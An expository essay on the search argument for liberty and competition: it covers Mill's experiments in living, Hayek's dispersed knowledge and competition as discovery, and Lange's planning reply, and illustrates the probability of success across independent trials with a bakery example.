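# Why many independent trials can beat a single plan: the search argument for liberty and competition, and the objections to it

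## What is the argument for many independent trials?

The search argument for liberty and competition holds that many people trying different things, each using what they alone know, will tend to find better solutions than one authority following one plan. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, used it to defend individual liberty, and the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek later used it to defend competition. Economists and philosophers have since turned parts of it into models of research spending, group problem solving and democratic policy. In this argument, a trial is one attempt to solve a problem when nobody knows the result beforehand. It can be a new product, a research project, a policy or a way of life.

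Bread will do as an example. A town with ten bakeries wants a better loaf. Under one arrangement a food ministry studies the matter, settles on a recipe and requires every bakery to use it. Under the other, each baker makes whatever loaf he or she thinks best, customers buy what they like, and bakers may copy one another. Defenders of the argument expect the ten free bakers to end up with the better bread, for these reasons:

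1. Nobody knows beforehand which solution is best.
2. Knowledge that bears on the problem is dispersed: many people hold pieces of it and nobody holds the whole.
3. People who are free to choose will make different trials.
4. People recognise the good results.
5. Good results spread.
6. Failures cost little to anyone beyond those who made them.

Conclusion: liberty and competition find better solutions than one central plan.

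### The premises in the bakery

If the ministry already knew the best recipe, there would be no need for ten experiments. Hayek agreed that the case for liberty depends on ignorance. In *The Case for Freedom* (1960), an extract from his book *The Constitution of Liberty* printed by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American free-market organisation, he wrote that among omniscient people there would be "little case for liberty". He trusted many separate efforts because "we rarely know which of us knows best". But sometimes planners do know enough. When Britain introduced its National Loaf in 1942, a fortified wholemeal bread meant to stretch scarce wheat and prevent rickets, officials had a fairly clear idea of what the bread had to achieve and how to make it, so the case for ten experiments was weaker.

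Careful study does not always remove the ignorance. Müller (2023), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calls an option a "hidden champion" when it is the best one available but a rival has better evidence behind it. A panel that weighs the evidence correctly will pass over a hidden champion, because the evidence favours a rival. For example, a loaf that rises for two days in a cold cellar might be the best in the country, yet every tasting on record favours the quick yeasted loaf because nobody has baked the slow one.

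Dispersed knowledge consists of everyday details that different people know. One baker has noticed that this year's local flour is weak, another that her oven runs hot at the back, and a third that most of his customers are old and want a soft crust. Each fact helps in choosing a recipe. A ministry could ask for some of this knowledge, but the bakers might not think to mention it, or might not be able to put it into words.

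Free people may not make different trials. Ten bakers with different ovens, customers and hunches may bake ten different loaves, or they may all choose the loaf that everyone currently thinks most promising. Arora, Hasan and Miles (2025), in *If You Had One Shot*, an economic study of drug development, describe it as conventional wisdom that many experimenters deciding separately will cover more approaches, but show that this depends on what each experimenter stands to gain. Firms that can each afford only one attempt have good reason to choose the approach that looks most likely to succeed, so they may all choose the same one.

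Selection determines which trials count as successes and are worth keeping. In the town, customers select by buying. Diffusion is the spread of a successful trial's result to people who did not run it, as when the other nine bakers learn the good recipe.

Ellerman's *Parallel Experimentation*, a paper on the economics of innovation, contrasts the ordinary business project, which wastes time, energy and money when it fails, with a project that releases a dangerous pathogen. A loaf made from contaminated flour is closer to the pathogen than to the ordinary waste of an unsold loaf. Hayek's own claim was weaker than premise 6. In the FEE extract he allowed for serious failure or relapse "even for the majority", and claimed only a high probability of a net gain.

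### What independence does to the odds

Let p be the chance that one trial succeeds and n the number of trials. Each trial fails with chance 1 − p. Trials are independent when their successes and failures do not depend on one another, so that knowing how one turned out says nothing about the rest. The chance that all of them fail is then the product of the separate chances, (1 − p)^n, and therefore

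chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each baker independently succeeds with probability p = 0.1, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.41 with five bakers, 0.65 with ten (1 − 0.9^10), and 0.88 with twenty, so each added baker raises it by less. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) uses the same expression in a model of how many research projects are worth funding. The expression treats success as all or nothing. When loaves vary in quality, the relevant measure is the expected maximum, which is the average quality of the best of n loaves.

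Now suppose all ten bakers copy one recipe, and the recipe alone decides whether the loaf is good. The chance that the town gets a good loaf is still 0.1, because ten ovens using the same recipe amount to one trial. The result is the same as under the ministry's arrangement, whether the bakers copied under orders or out of admiration.

The average number of good bakeries is one in both cases. With a single recipe, all ten bakeries succeed one time in ten and otherwise none do, whereas with ten independent recipes, usually none, one or two succeed. So before anyone compares or copies loaves, a customer who picks a bakery at random is no more likely to get good bread from the free bakers than from the ministry's. The whole advantage comes afterwards, when customers notice the good loaf and the other bakers copy it. If both steps work perfectly, every customer's chance of good bread rises from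 0.1 to 0.65. If either fails, the town benefits little even when one of its bakers is very good.

Most real cases lie between full independence and plain copying. Arora, Hasan and Miles separate an approach, the idea behind an attempt, from its implementation, how well someone carries it out. Suppose a recipe has a 0.2 chance of being sound, and a baker has a 0.5 chance of making a sound recipe work. As before, each baker alone has a 0.1 chance of success, and ten bakers with unrelated recipes have a 0.65 chance that at least one succeeds. If ten bakers share a recipe and it is sound, at least one will almost certainly make it work, but their joint chance cannot exceed 0.2, the chance that the recipe is sound, however many more join. In Arora and colleagues' example, one approach has a 0.5 chance of being viable, another has a 0.4 chance, and any attempt at a viable approach works half the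 time. Two attempts at the better approach give a 0.375 chance of at least one success, while one attempt at each gives 0.4, even though the second approach is the weaker bet on its own.

Trials are correlated when they tend to succeed or fail together because they share a method, a source of information or an incentive. The formula requires independent outcomes, which independent decisions don't guarantee. Ten bakers who take no orders and never confer can still produce correlated trials because they all read the same cookbook.

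This may be worse on hard problems. *The Montparnasse Algorithm for RNA Design* (2026) describes a program that runs 100 processes at once on RNA-design puzzles, and reports that the formula fits separate searches well on easy puzzles and badly on hard ones. On a hard puzzle, the searches drift to the same partial designs and get stuck on the same faults, so the extra searches mostly repeat work. If bread, medicine and public policy behave similarly, trials are least independent on the hard problems, where people most want many of them.

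### Hills and local peaks

A search landscape represents a problem as terrain, where each place is a possible solution and its height is that solution's quality. Similar solutions lie close together, so two bread recipes that differ by a pinch of salt are neighbours, while a white loaf and a dark rye are far apart. A local peak is a solution that is better than all those near it but not the best overall. *Cognitive Democracy* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2012) describes difficult social problems as landscapes with many peaks, where people who can see only part of the landscape easily settle for a poor solution.

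Suppose the ministry starts from its official white loaf and each year keeps any small change that improves it. The loaf gets better until every small change would make it worse. The rye may be much better, but the recipes between the two are worse than what the town already eats, so nobody who keeps only small improvements will reach it. Ten bakers who start from different recipes and improve them the same way will arrive at several different loaves, and the town can compare them.

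Ellerman calls the ministry's method series experimentation, which puts all the resources into the most promising attempt, and then into the next. Parallel experimentation runs several attempts at once. The formula gives both methods the same chance of success, so a ministry that tried ten unrelated recipes over ten years would also reach 0.65. It would wait longer for good bread, but it could save flour by stopping at the first success. Ellerman worries more about how organisations judge a series. They compare this year's result with last year's, and can truthfully report steady progress even when the approach they are improving has little potential. Parallel trials let them compare their result with what other people achieved in the same year.

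As decisions are added, a landscape soon has too many places to try them all. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026) simulates an industry of 100 firms that each make 48 yes-or-no decisions, which allows about 281 trillion combinations. The value of each decision depends on some of the others, and more of these links make the landscape more rugged. The firms start at different points on the same landscape, and discovery means the best combination that any firm finds. The bakery argument likewise measures success by the best loaf in town, not the average one. This measure is reasonable only to the extent that the best loaf spreads.

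### Three claims that people run together

So far the reasoning supports only the claim that many trials beat one, if they are independent enough and someone picks out and spreads the successes. Defenders of liberty usually also want to claim that decentralised trials beat centrally chosen ones, and that people should therefore be free. Each of these further claims needs premises beyond the formula.

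The calculation alone doesn't favour decentralisation, because a ministry that baked ten unrelated loaves in a test kitchen would have the same 0.65 chance of success. Scherer says that a single firm, a government agency or a market of many firms may run parallel paths. To prefer the ten bakers, one has to add that they know things the ministry cannot collect, or that ten people choosing separately will produce more variety than one office would. Better local knowledge could raise p, and if each baker's chance rose from 0.1 to 0.15, the ten together would have a 0.80 chance. Greater variety would bring the trials closer to independence.

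A single organisation running many trials might vary them less than separate firms would, or more. Scherer warns that it may favour certain broad approaches, which would make its trials correlated. But in the model of Arora and colleagues, one firm with two attempts has more reason to try different approaches than two firms with one attempt each, because a second success is worth nothing to a firm that already has one. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between industries such as bread and drugs.

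Decentralised trials need not be competitive. Swartz (2006), in *Competition of Experimentation?*, imagines scientists in a laboratory who try different ideas during the day and swap notes over lunch. Bennett, in *Experiments in Distributive Justice and Their Limits*, argues that an experiment in the ordinary scientific sense has no necessary connection with competition, and that one person's success can simply be good news for everybody who learns from it. Farrell and Shalizi argue that democracy can search better than markets can, because it brings people with different views of a problem into direct contact. Someone could therefore accept all six premises and still ask why the conclusion includes competition.

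The claim that people should be free depends on a value judgement that finding better solutions matters enough to outweigh the drawbacks of freedom. It also needs a reason why trials that require central permission are not enough. Müller offers one through the example of a town where three groups, with 65, 25 and 10 per cent of the votes, share a goal but disagree about policies A, B and C. Policy C is the best, but only the smallest group believes in it. The majority adopts A, which works tolerably, and the town keeps it. The smallest group can't try C until it convinces the others, who would only be convinced by seeing C tried. If each group may instead run its own policy in its own district, C's results persuade the 25 per cent first and, some years later, the 65 per cent.

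Hayek wants to extend freedom to everyone because nobody can know in advance who will make the useful trial, and that unknown person can have the freedom only if everyone has it. In the FEE extract, he objects to an exclusive right to prevent others from trying, not to planning or organisation as such. The ministry may therefore open an eleventh bakery and sell its official loaf there, but it may not close the other ten.

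The argument for many trials does not by itself justify individual liberty. Bennett points out that countries with different institutions would also count as a set of trials, whatever freedom each allowed its citizens. He goes further for experiments about justice, arguing that a strictly impartial experimenter could not rule out communities that deny their members the right to leave. Anyone who would forbid such a community regardless of what others might learn from it is relying on a reason for liberty other than search.

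## Why did Mill want many experiments in living?

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people should be free to live in different ways, both because others can learn from the results and because choosing one's own way of life is part of living well. He called these ways of life "experiments of living". Each is a trial because the person who takes up a religion, a form of marriage or a line of work doesn't know how it will turn out.

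### From free opinions to free lives

The argument begins in the book's second chapter, which defends free discussion. People are fallible, so an opinion the authorities silence may be true. If it is false, it may still contain some truth the accepted opinion lacks. Even when the accepted opinion is wholly true, people who never hear it challenged come to hold it as a prejudice and in time forget what it meant.

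Mill considers the objection that governments already levy taxes and wage wars on fallible judgement, so they should also be allowed to suppress opinions they sincerely think dangerous. He answers that people may act on a belief because every attempt to refute it has failed, but a government that forbids such attempts loses this reason for confidence.

In the third chapter, Mill applies this reasoning to conduct. People can be wrong about how to live, just as they can be wrong about what is true, so "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically". A forbidden way of life may be better than the customary one. If it is worse, it may still have some merit that people could combine with the merits of the old way. And if custom is best, people who follow it only because everyone does soon forget the reasons for it. But Mill allows actions less freedom than opinions. Experimenters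 must bear the risk themselves, and society may stop conduct that harms others.

Mill calls custom presumptive evidence of what experience has taught other people, and he wants the young to learn it. But the people who formed a custom may have had too narrow an experience, or misread it. Or they may have read it correctly, but their custom may not suit an unusual person or unusual circumstances. And someone who follows even a good and suitable custom merely because it is the custom gets no practice in judging or choosing.

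Mill thinks only a few people make experiments that would improve on established practice if others adopted them. When the chance of success is that low, the number of experiments matters a great deal. If one experiment in a hundred is an improvement and the experiments are independent, ten of them have about a 0.10 chance of including at least one improvement, and two hundred have about a 0.87 chance. An authority could not easily license only the promising ones, because Mill says unoriginal people cannot see beforehand what originality will do for them, and that if they could, it would not be originality.

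Mill argues that no actual public has forbidden only what experience has condemned since the beginning of the world. Where the Puritans had power, in New England and in Britain under the Commonwealth, they tried to put down music, dancing and the theatre, though universal experience had hardly condemned them. This is a reason to distrust censors, even those who promise to keep to that limit, but it doesn't show that every question about how to live is still open.

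### What Mill took from Humboldt

Mill took the book's epigraph from Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian scholar and statesman who held that the proper aim of human beings is to develop all their powers into a harmonious whole. Humboldt thought this required "freedom, and variety of situations". Variety of situations matters to the search argument because it helps make trials independent.

Mill feared that England was losing its variety. People of different ranks, districts and trades had once lived in what were almost different worlds, and now they read the same things, went to the same places and hoped for the same things. He blamed education, better communications, commerce and, above all, the power of public opinion. Education and railways leave people free to experiment, but can make their trials correlated. Mill praised liberty for allowing "as many possible independent centres of improvement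 as there are individuals", but liberty does not guarantee that individuals will be independent in what they try.

Mill's historical evidence is weak. He credits Europe's progress to the many different paths its people took, and says China stood still for thousands of years because its institutions made people alike. Europe and China differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate one cause, and Mill offers no evidence that China stagnated. He concedes that Europeans on different paths were intolerant of one another and would gladly have forced everyone onto their own. By his account, Europe's variety survived largely because attempts to impose uniformity failed. This supports the value of many trials more than it supports the claim that liberty produces them.

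### Choosing as part of a good life

Mill also claims that individuality is itself part of well-being. He says in the third chapter that he could end his argument once he has shown that individuality develops human beings. He goes on to argue that it also benefits other people, in order to persuade readers who do not want liberty themselves.

The value of choosing how to live is separate from the value of discovering good ways to live. Mill allows that somebody might be guided down a good path without ever exercising judgement, and asks what that person's "comparative worth as a human being" would be. The search argument doesn't help answer this question, because the person already has the good result. Conversely, an authority that assigned people to ways of life by lottery might collect better evidence than volunteers could provide, while leaving people no choice in how they live.

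At New Lanark in Scotland, the manufacturer and later socialist Robert Owen housed, schooled and drilled his workers according to his own principles, and described the village as an experiment. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, notes that the venture was very profitable and that Owen wanted an orderly, disciplined population, not an autonomous one. Owen later proposed applying the same principles to the whole nation. Schliesser suggests that *On Liberty* can be read as an attack on the spirit of this early Owenism. Mill could object that Owen had run only one experiment, and that the villagers had not chosen it.

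Mill also doubts that there is one best life to find. He compares ways of life with coats and boots, which fit only when they are made to measure or the buyer has a whole warehouse to choose from. Suppose 70 of a town's 100 residents flourish under one way of life and 30 under another. A rule that enforces the first serves 70 people well, while freedom can serve all 100 without anyone inventing a new way of life or copying a neighbor's. Success in the bakery argument meant the quality of the best loaf in town, which is the wrong measure where people need different loaves.

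Mill also claims that adults usually know their own good better than anyone else does. Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, argues that this claim, and not the value of individuality, supports Mill's absolute ban on coercing people for their own benefit. The case for varied experiments rests instead on how they educate people. Turner thinks that if psychologists showed that people judge their own interests badly, Mill might relax the ban and still want varied experiments.

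### Copying without competition

Experiments in living do not require competition. Bennett gives the example of families working out how to care for elderly parents. A family that finds a good way takes nothing from the others, and they copy it because they want to do well by their own parents. A baker, by contrast, copies a rival's better loaf to keep his customers.

Mill kept liberty and free trade apart. He considered trade a social act, which society may in principle regulate but should leave free because this gives people cheaper and better goods. So *On Liberty* is not by itself a defence of economic competition, and Hayek's case for prices and profit as tests needs further premises. Kelly (2006), in *Liberalism and epistemic diversity*, adds that the phrase "market-place of ideas" is a poor description of Mill's view. A working market discourages people from making what nobody will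 buy, which is why hardly anyone now makes penny-farthing bicycles. Mill wanted even false opinions to stay in circulation, because people understand a truth better when they have to defend it.

In Mill's scheme, people adopt better ways of living by voluntary imitation. Someone who finds a better way may claim only "freedom to point out the way", and may not force others to follow. Government can help by collecting the experience of many trials and passing it on. Mill also saw value in failed trials. In his *Autobiography* (1873), he recalls welcoming co-operative societies and other socialist experiments whether they succeeded or failed, because the members would either learn to work for the common good or discover what prevented them from doing so.

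Voluntary imitation can be slow, however, because a family that ignores a better way of living may carry on for generations, whereas a firm that ignores a better method may go bankrupt. Mill also complained that most of his contemporaries did only what others of their station did. If he was right, such people will start few experiments and be slow to copy a successful one while only a minority practises it. Mill trusted that the average person can recognise a good initiative and follow it, but he offered little evidence for this.

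Criticism might help people choose which ways of life to copy. Mill permits people to avoid an eccentric and to warn others against him, so long as they don't aim to punish him. Swan (2007), in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry*, points out that an unquestioned new way of life has the same defect as an unquestioned tradition. Yet the disapproval that exposes a bad experiment can also frighten people out of trying a good one, and Swan finds it hard to say which disapproval Mill's principles allow.

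### Can living a certain way show what is valuable?

Experiments can clearly test ways of reaching a goal. If two households want healthy children and feed them differently, the results are evidence about diet. It is much less obvious that an experiment could show whether health, piety or independence is worth wanting. Bennett finds Mill's text unclear about whether he had in mind testing goals or testing ways of reaching them.

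*John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (Anderson, 1991) gives the bolder reading and takes Mill's own life as the model experiment. His father, James Mill, raised him on the doctrines of Jeremy Bentham, who judged actions by the pleasure and pain they produce. *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* explains that Bentham recognised no differences of quality between pleasures. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about at once. He realised he would not, and felt he had nothing left to live for. Some months later he wept over a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel, in which a boy resolves to take his dead father's place in the family, and he began to recover. Wordsworth's poems helped him further in 1828.

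In the passages Schliesser quotes, Anderson treats such a life as a valid test of a conception of the good. To pass, the conception has to give a person a self-understanding he finds compelling, and explain and resolve his predicament. On this reading, Bentham's theory failed because it gave Mill no remedy for his crisis.

The example shows that trying to live by a theory of value can expose a failure that argument alone might not have revealed. But it is a single life with nothing to compare it with. Mill says he was in a dull state of nerves that everybody is liable to, and he blames an education that trained his powers of analysis and neglected his feelings. A follower of Bentham could therefore blame the schooling rather than the theory. Mill's own conclusion partly supports this reply, because he never stopped believing that happiness is the end of life. He now thought that people reach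 it only by aiming at something else, which is a discovery about means. He also came to count the cultivation of feeling among the prime necessities of well-being, which looks more like a discovery about what a happy life contains. Anderson's reading is more convincing for this second change than for the first.

A way of life also shapes the people who judge it. Owen taught his principles to the children of New Lanark from an early age, so their contentment as adults would be poor evidence that the principles were right. Mill recognised this problem in discussing Mormon polygamy. He accepted that the women entered these marriages as voluntarily as other women entered theirs, but he attributed their consent to customs that taught women to think marriage the one thing needful. He condemned the institution, though he opposed suppressing it by force provided that dissatisfied members were free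 to leave. So he did not take the participants' approval as final proof. He had written in the second chapter that people need discussion to show them how to interpret experience, and the same must hold for ways of life.

Bennett describes a more cautious view, on which a moral principle can be true whatever the facts are, but people may still need facts to discover it. Living through a real dilemma may sharpen their judgement more than imagining one, or trying an unfamiliar arrangement may lead them to reasons nobody had considered. The experiment then provides evidence and ideas, which people still have to evaluate.

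### Experiments in justice

Muldoon (2015), in *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, extends Mill's idea to political philosophy. Many philosophers hold that political rules are justified by reasons all citizens can share, an approach they call public reason. Muldoon would instead justify a political culture by people's ability to reject the consensus and try alternatives. He thinks larger social experiments can explore how people ought to treat one another as well as what makes a life go well, and that this exploration never ends. But an experiment with inheritance law, unlike a change of diet, requires other people to take part.

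The political economist Mark Pennington proposed institutions for experiments of this larger kind in his book *Robust Political Economy* (2011). His subject was distributive justice, or who should get what. Since nobody can be sure of the right principles, he argued, institutions should help people to learn them. He wanted the state to enforce property rights but not redistribute, while families, firms and neighbourhood associations adopted their own rules for sharing and people joined or left as they chose. Everyone could then learn the merits of each rule from the differences in results, including inequalities. Pennington modelled this proposal on Hayek's argument for markets.

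Bennett denies that the model fits. Markets draw on dispersed knowledge, whereas a principle of justice can be short enough for one person to hold in mind, such as "make the worst-off as well off as possible". Applying that principle does take dispersed knowledge, because someone has to find out which taxes and wages would help the worst-off, but learning whether the principle is correct is a separate task.

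Experiments in living also lack a measure of success like profit. A community that shares nothing may grow rich, but its wealth supports its rule of not sharing only if prosperity is what justice requires, and the experiment was supposed to help settle that question.

Bennett thinks Mill offers Pennington a better foundation, since communities can run their trials in parallel, but that the evidence would still be poor. People would have to live sincerely by a principle for years, and outsiders would mostly judge the outcome by the moral beliefs they already held. Self-interest would also distort the results. High earners would be drawn to communities that don't redistribute, and people born with serious illnesses to communities that compensate for bad luck, so membership would reflect who gains from a rule, not whether the rule is just. Experiments with religious or artistic lives have less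 of this problem, because the experimenters themselves receive most of the benefit of a good discovery.

Meanwhile some people must live under unjust rules, and they may have to go on doing so even after everyone has learned the answer. If the experiments persuaded most people that justice requires redistribution across the whole society, a democracy could enact it by majority vote, but Pennington's system would in effect need unanimous consent. This difference could outweigh better learning. To use invented numbers, if Pennington's system had a 0.6 chance of finding the right principle and then a 0.2 chance of putting it into effect, its chance of doing both would be 0.12. A democracy with chances of 0.4 and 0.7 would have a 0.28 chance. The problem doesn't arise if the right principle is libertarian, because Pennington's system puts that into effect from the start. Bennett concludes that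 the argument is weak and mostly favours letting countries or federal states try different policies.

Pennington's best reply comes from a principle he restates in *Robust Political Economy Revisited* (2016), that his critics should judge a proposed institution by the same problems of ignorance and bad incentives as the situation it is meant to correct. Voters in a democracy don't know what justice requires either, and Bennett grants that they may have little reason to inform themselves. A mistaken majority imposes its error on everybody, while a mistaken voluntary community harms mainly its own members, who may leave. People would therefore live under unjust rules in both systems, but any one error might harm fewer of them in Pennington's. In *Robust Political Economy and the Priority of Markets* (2017), Pennington argues on similar grounds that a constitution that prioritizes consensual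 exchange is more likely to sustain cooperation for mutual advantage.

This weakens the complaint about living under unjust rules, but it provides no measure of success to replace profit. It also assumes that people can afford to leave. The poorest members of an ungenerous community may have neither the money to move nor a richer community willing to take them. Nobody can leave the property rules that all the communities share, so if those rules are unjust, Pennington's system imposes that mistake on everybody.

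## Why did Hayek think competition finds what a planner cannot?

Hayek gave two reasons for preferring competition to central planning. In 1945 he argued that prices let people act on knowledge that already exists but that no planner could collect. In lectures of 1946 and 1968 he described competition as a way of finding out things nobody knows yet. A planner who somehow collected everything people know would answer the first argument but not the second.

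### Knowledge that no ministry can collect

Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the real problem is how a society can use knowledge that no one person has. If one mind knew every resource, every method of production and everybody's wants, it could work out the best use of the resources by logic alone. But these facts are scattered among separate people, who hold incomplete and often contradictory pieces of them.

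In Hayek's account everybody plans, including a baker who orders flour for next week. The dispute is whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many people should plan separately. He calls the second competition. He grants that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, though somebody has to choose them. His case rests on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers would otherwise sail half empty. Someone else knows of a machine that stands idle part of the week, or a surplus stock that could cover a shortage. Hayek thinks such facts are as useful to society as knowledge of better techniques.

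These facts are hard to send to a ministry. Many are out of date by the time a report arrives. Others are lost in the statistics, because a statistician must combine things that differ in place and quality. A table showing 400 tonnes of flour in a county adds strong flour to weak, and flour at the mill to flour in a village cut off by snow. In his 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek added that much of this knowledge is an ability to notice certain conditions, which people could not describe in detail to a government agency.

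Hayek concludes that the person on the spot should decide. But that person knows little about the rest of the economy, and has to fit his plans to everyone else's.

### How the price of tin does the work

Prices supply the missing information, and Hayek uses tin to show how. Suppose a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. The few buyers who feel the change directly look for tin elsewhere and bid up its price. Other users can't tell which of the two events raised the price and don't need to, because in both cases they should use less. Some switch to a substitute, perhaps aluminium, which raises the price of aluminium, so its users start looking for substitutes too. The change also affects everything made of tin. In the end tens of thousands of people are saving tin, though nobody ordered them to and perhaps only a handful know the cause.

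To ration a scarce material as well as a price does, a ministry would need to know how much each user loses by giving it up. In an invented example, three industries each use ten tonnes of tin a year, and the supply falls by ten tonnes. Toymakers lose £5 for each tonne they give up, because they can use wood instead. Roofers lose £20 a tonne and canners £100. If the ministry cut every industry's ration by a third, the total loss would be about £417. If instead the price rises by £10 a tonne, the toymakers give up all ten of their tonnes, the others use as much as before, and the loss is £50. The ministry could order the same result if it knew the three figures, but each industry has a reason to exaggerate its own. When tin is allocated by price, the toymakers only have to compare the price with what tin is worth to them.

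But a price measures what people are able and willing to pay, so if the canners were feeding a poor district, they might have to give up their tin. Hayek conceded in the 1968 lecture that markets do not generally satisfy more important needs before less important ones. Following prices also takes effort. *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness*, a short note that calls its own idea "seriously underbaked", points out that the standard theory guarantees equilibrium only if there is a market for every future contingency, and each participant would then have to follow an enormous number of prices. This is a problem for the textbook theory more than for Hayek, who claimed only that people move in the right direction.

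The tin users all respond to one signal, and the system works because they respond in the same direction. This isn't search in the sense of the bakery argument, where ten bakers looking for a better loaf do best when their trials are independent. The 1945 essay therefore supports the premise that knowledge is dispersed, but it doesn't show that many trials find better solutions than one.

### Facts that nobody has yet

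Hayek's second argument introduces trials. In *The Meaning of Competition*, a 1946 lecture, he argued that the economists' model of "perfect competition" is in some respects the opposite of competition in the everyday sense. He explained why in the 1968 lecture. The model assumes that everyone already knows the essential facts, such as which goods people want and how cheaply firms can make them. If they did, they would have no reason to compete.

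Nobody would hold a race, an examination or a poetry competition if they already knew who would win. Hayek concludes that competition is worth having only to the extent that its results are unpredictable and differ from what anyone would have aimed at. Competition must therefore disappoint some participants.

In the bakery town, a baker already knows that one oven runs hot at the back. But perhaps nobody, including the customers, knows whether people would pay double for a loaf that takes two days to make. A ministry could collect every fact anyone in town knows and still not know this. To find out, somebody has to bake the loaf and put it on sale. Hayek says that competition has to discover even which things are goods, and that prices help by showing people where it is worth searching. The economist Pedro Bento later turned this idea into a formal model of innovation.

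Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* illustrates the point with the Walkman. Sony's surveys consistently found no demand for a portable tape player that could not record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched one in 1979. The essay argues that people wanted the Walkman partly because it existed, so no earlier data could have revealed the demand. This is plausible, but the essay picked the example after it had succeeded and leaves out products that failed after managers launched them despite unfavorable surveys. The story is also better evidence that a trial was necessary than that rival firms were. Morita needed the authority to launch the product and money he could afford to lose, and the head of a state factory might have had both.

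### Freedom for people nobody can name

In the second chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek argued that freedom should extend to everyone because nobody knows beforehand who will make the useful trial. This argument counts against letting only people chosen by an authority make trials. He added that a freedom that only one person in a million uses may do more for the rest of society than one that everybody uses.

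Suppose a million people are free to try to make a certain kind of discovery, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If the chances are independent, at least one person will almost certainly succeed. Now suppose a licensing office admits only a thousand people, but each is ten times as likely to succeed as the average person. The chance of at least one discovery falls to about 1 in 10. To do as well as letting everyone try, the office would have to find people about a thousand times as likely to succeed as the average. Hayek's argument is weaker against an office that admits nearly everyone and turns away only people with a record of dangerous accidents, because it would lose few discoveries.

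But if nobody can foresee who will use a freedom well, nobody can foresee who will misuse it either. So general freedom is a good bet only if people keep the good results and the bad ones stay small.

The 1968 lecture applies the same reasoning to markets. Competition improves people's prospects in general without guaranteeing a benefit to any particular person. If the majority can stop the few who are ready to experiment, the discoveries will not happen. Competition also pushes rivals to copy improvements, because they lose income if they don't. Hayek calls this "impersonal coercion" and thinks it is one reason people dislike competition. This pressure could spread a good method faster than Mill's voluntary imitation does, but it will spread a bad method just as fast if the bad one is more profitable.

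### Lange's reply

Hayek was writing during the socialist calculation debate. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises had argued that without private ownership of factories and materials there could be no market prices for them, so planners could not tell an economical method from a wasteful one. The Polish economist Oskar Lange agreed that planners needed prices, but thought a planning board could find them without private ownership.

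Lange restated his method of the 1930s in "The Computer and the Market" (1967). The planning board starts with any set of prices. It raises a price when demand exceeds supply, lowers it when supply exceeds demand, and repeats this until the two match. Suppose that at a price of p pounds a tonne, factories want 200 − 10p tonnes of tin and mines offer 10p tonnes. The board doesn't know these formulas. It tries £6 and finds that factories want 140 tonnes while mines offer 60. If it adds £1 for every 40 tonnes of shortage, the price goes to £8, then £9, then £9.50, and approaches £10, where factories want 100 tonnes and mines offer 100. If it changes the price by £5 for every 40 tonnes of shortage or surplus, the price jumps from £6 to £16 and then falls to £1, further from £10 each time. Lange admitted in 1967 that his original essay had assumed the process would settle.

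This is a serious answer to the 1945 argument. The board doesn't need to know what the factory managers know, because the managers can look at its price and decide how to save tin, just as Hayek's tin users do. It still leaves Hayek's worries that conditions may change faster than the board can revise its prices, and that one official price for tin ignores differences in place and grade. But these are partly matters of degree, since private sellers are also slow to change some prices.

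The scheme is a weaker reply to the 1968 argument. It finds prices only for goods already on the board's list, so someone still has to think of new ones. The board could let managers launch new products at their own risk, but the more freely it did so, the more its system would resemble the market it was supposed to replace.

Both sides gave ground. In *Socialist Calculation* (1940), his reply to Lange, Hayek declared two parts of the debate closed. He believed economists had given up on planning in physical units such as energy, without prices or values, and on having the planning authority calculate the values itself. Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, records that Lange received this article in the summer of 1940, promised an answer by the autumn, and did not produce one for about 25 years. When a publisher proposed a second edition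 of Lange's book in 1945, Lange replied that the book was too far from his current views to revise. Kowalik's explanation is that Lange was moving towards a mixed economy of public and private firms with a fully developed market.

Hayek accepted in 1945 that a single mind with all the information might reach the same solution as the market. In 1968 he went further and said that the market produces less than people could produce if someone could enter everything that anyone knew or could learn into one computer. He also called the cost of discovery "considerable". But he argued that nobody has such a computer, so the market should be compared with other methods that people can actually use.

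### Would a better computer change the answer?

By 1967 Lange thought that computers had reopened the question of central calculation. He wrote that a computer could solve his equations in less than a second, which made the market look like an old-fashioned calculating device, slow and prone to booms and slumps before it reached an answer. He still saw a use for markets, because some problems were too complex or too expensive for any computer, and planners needed real sales to confirm their forecasts of what consumers wanted.

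Lange also argued that markets are a poor guide to long-term investment. Today's prices reflect today's conditions, but investment changes those conditions. The television industry created the demand for television sets, so earlier prices could not have reflected it. This is close to the lesson of the Walkman, but Lange drew the opposite conclusion from Hayek. He wanted the authorities to choose an aim, such as the fastest growth of national income, and have computers work out what each resource would be worth in pursuing it. A single plan has an advantage when investments depend on one another, as television sets depend on transmitters. But its calculations would rest on one set of guesses about products that don't exist yet, and if those guesses were wrong, all the investments based on them would fail together.

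*Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* sidesteps this difficulty by assuming that the planners already have a list of the outputs they want. Computers can help them produce what is on the list, but Hayek thought a large part of competition's purpose was to discover what belongs on it.

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) examines a simulation that compares a planner with two kinds of market. Each simulated economy has 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner receives estimates of demand that are wrong by about 3 per cent on average, and calculates how much every sector must produce to supply its customers and the other sectors. For example, if making a tonne of steel uses 0.2 tonnes of steel and customers want 80 tonnes, the industry has to make 100. In the markets, firms adjust output and prices over ten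 rounds, and the second market has extra protection against shortages. The program then gives each system a loss score that combines eleven kinds of failure, including unmet demand, inequality and poor quality.

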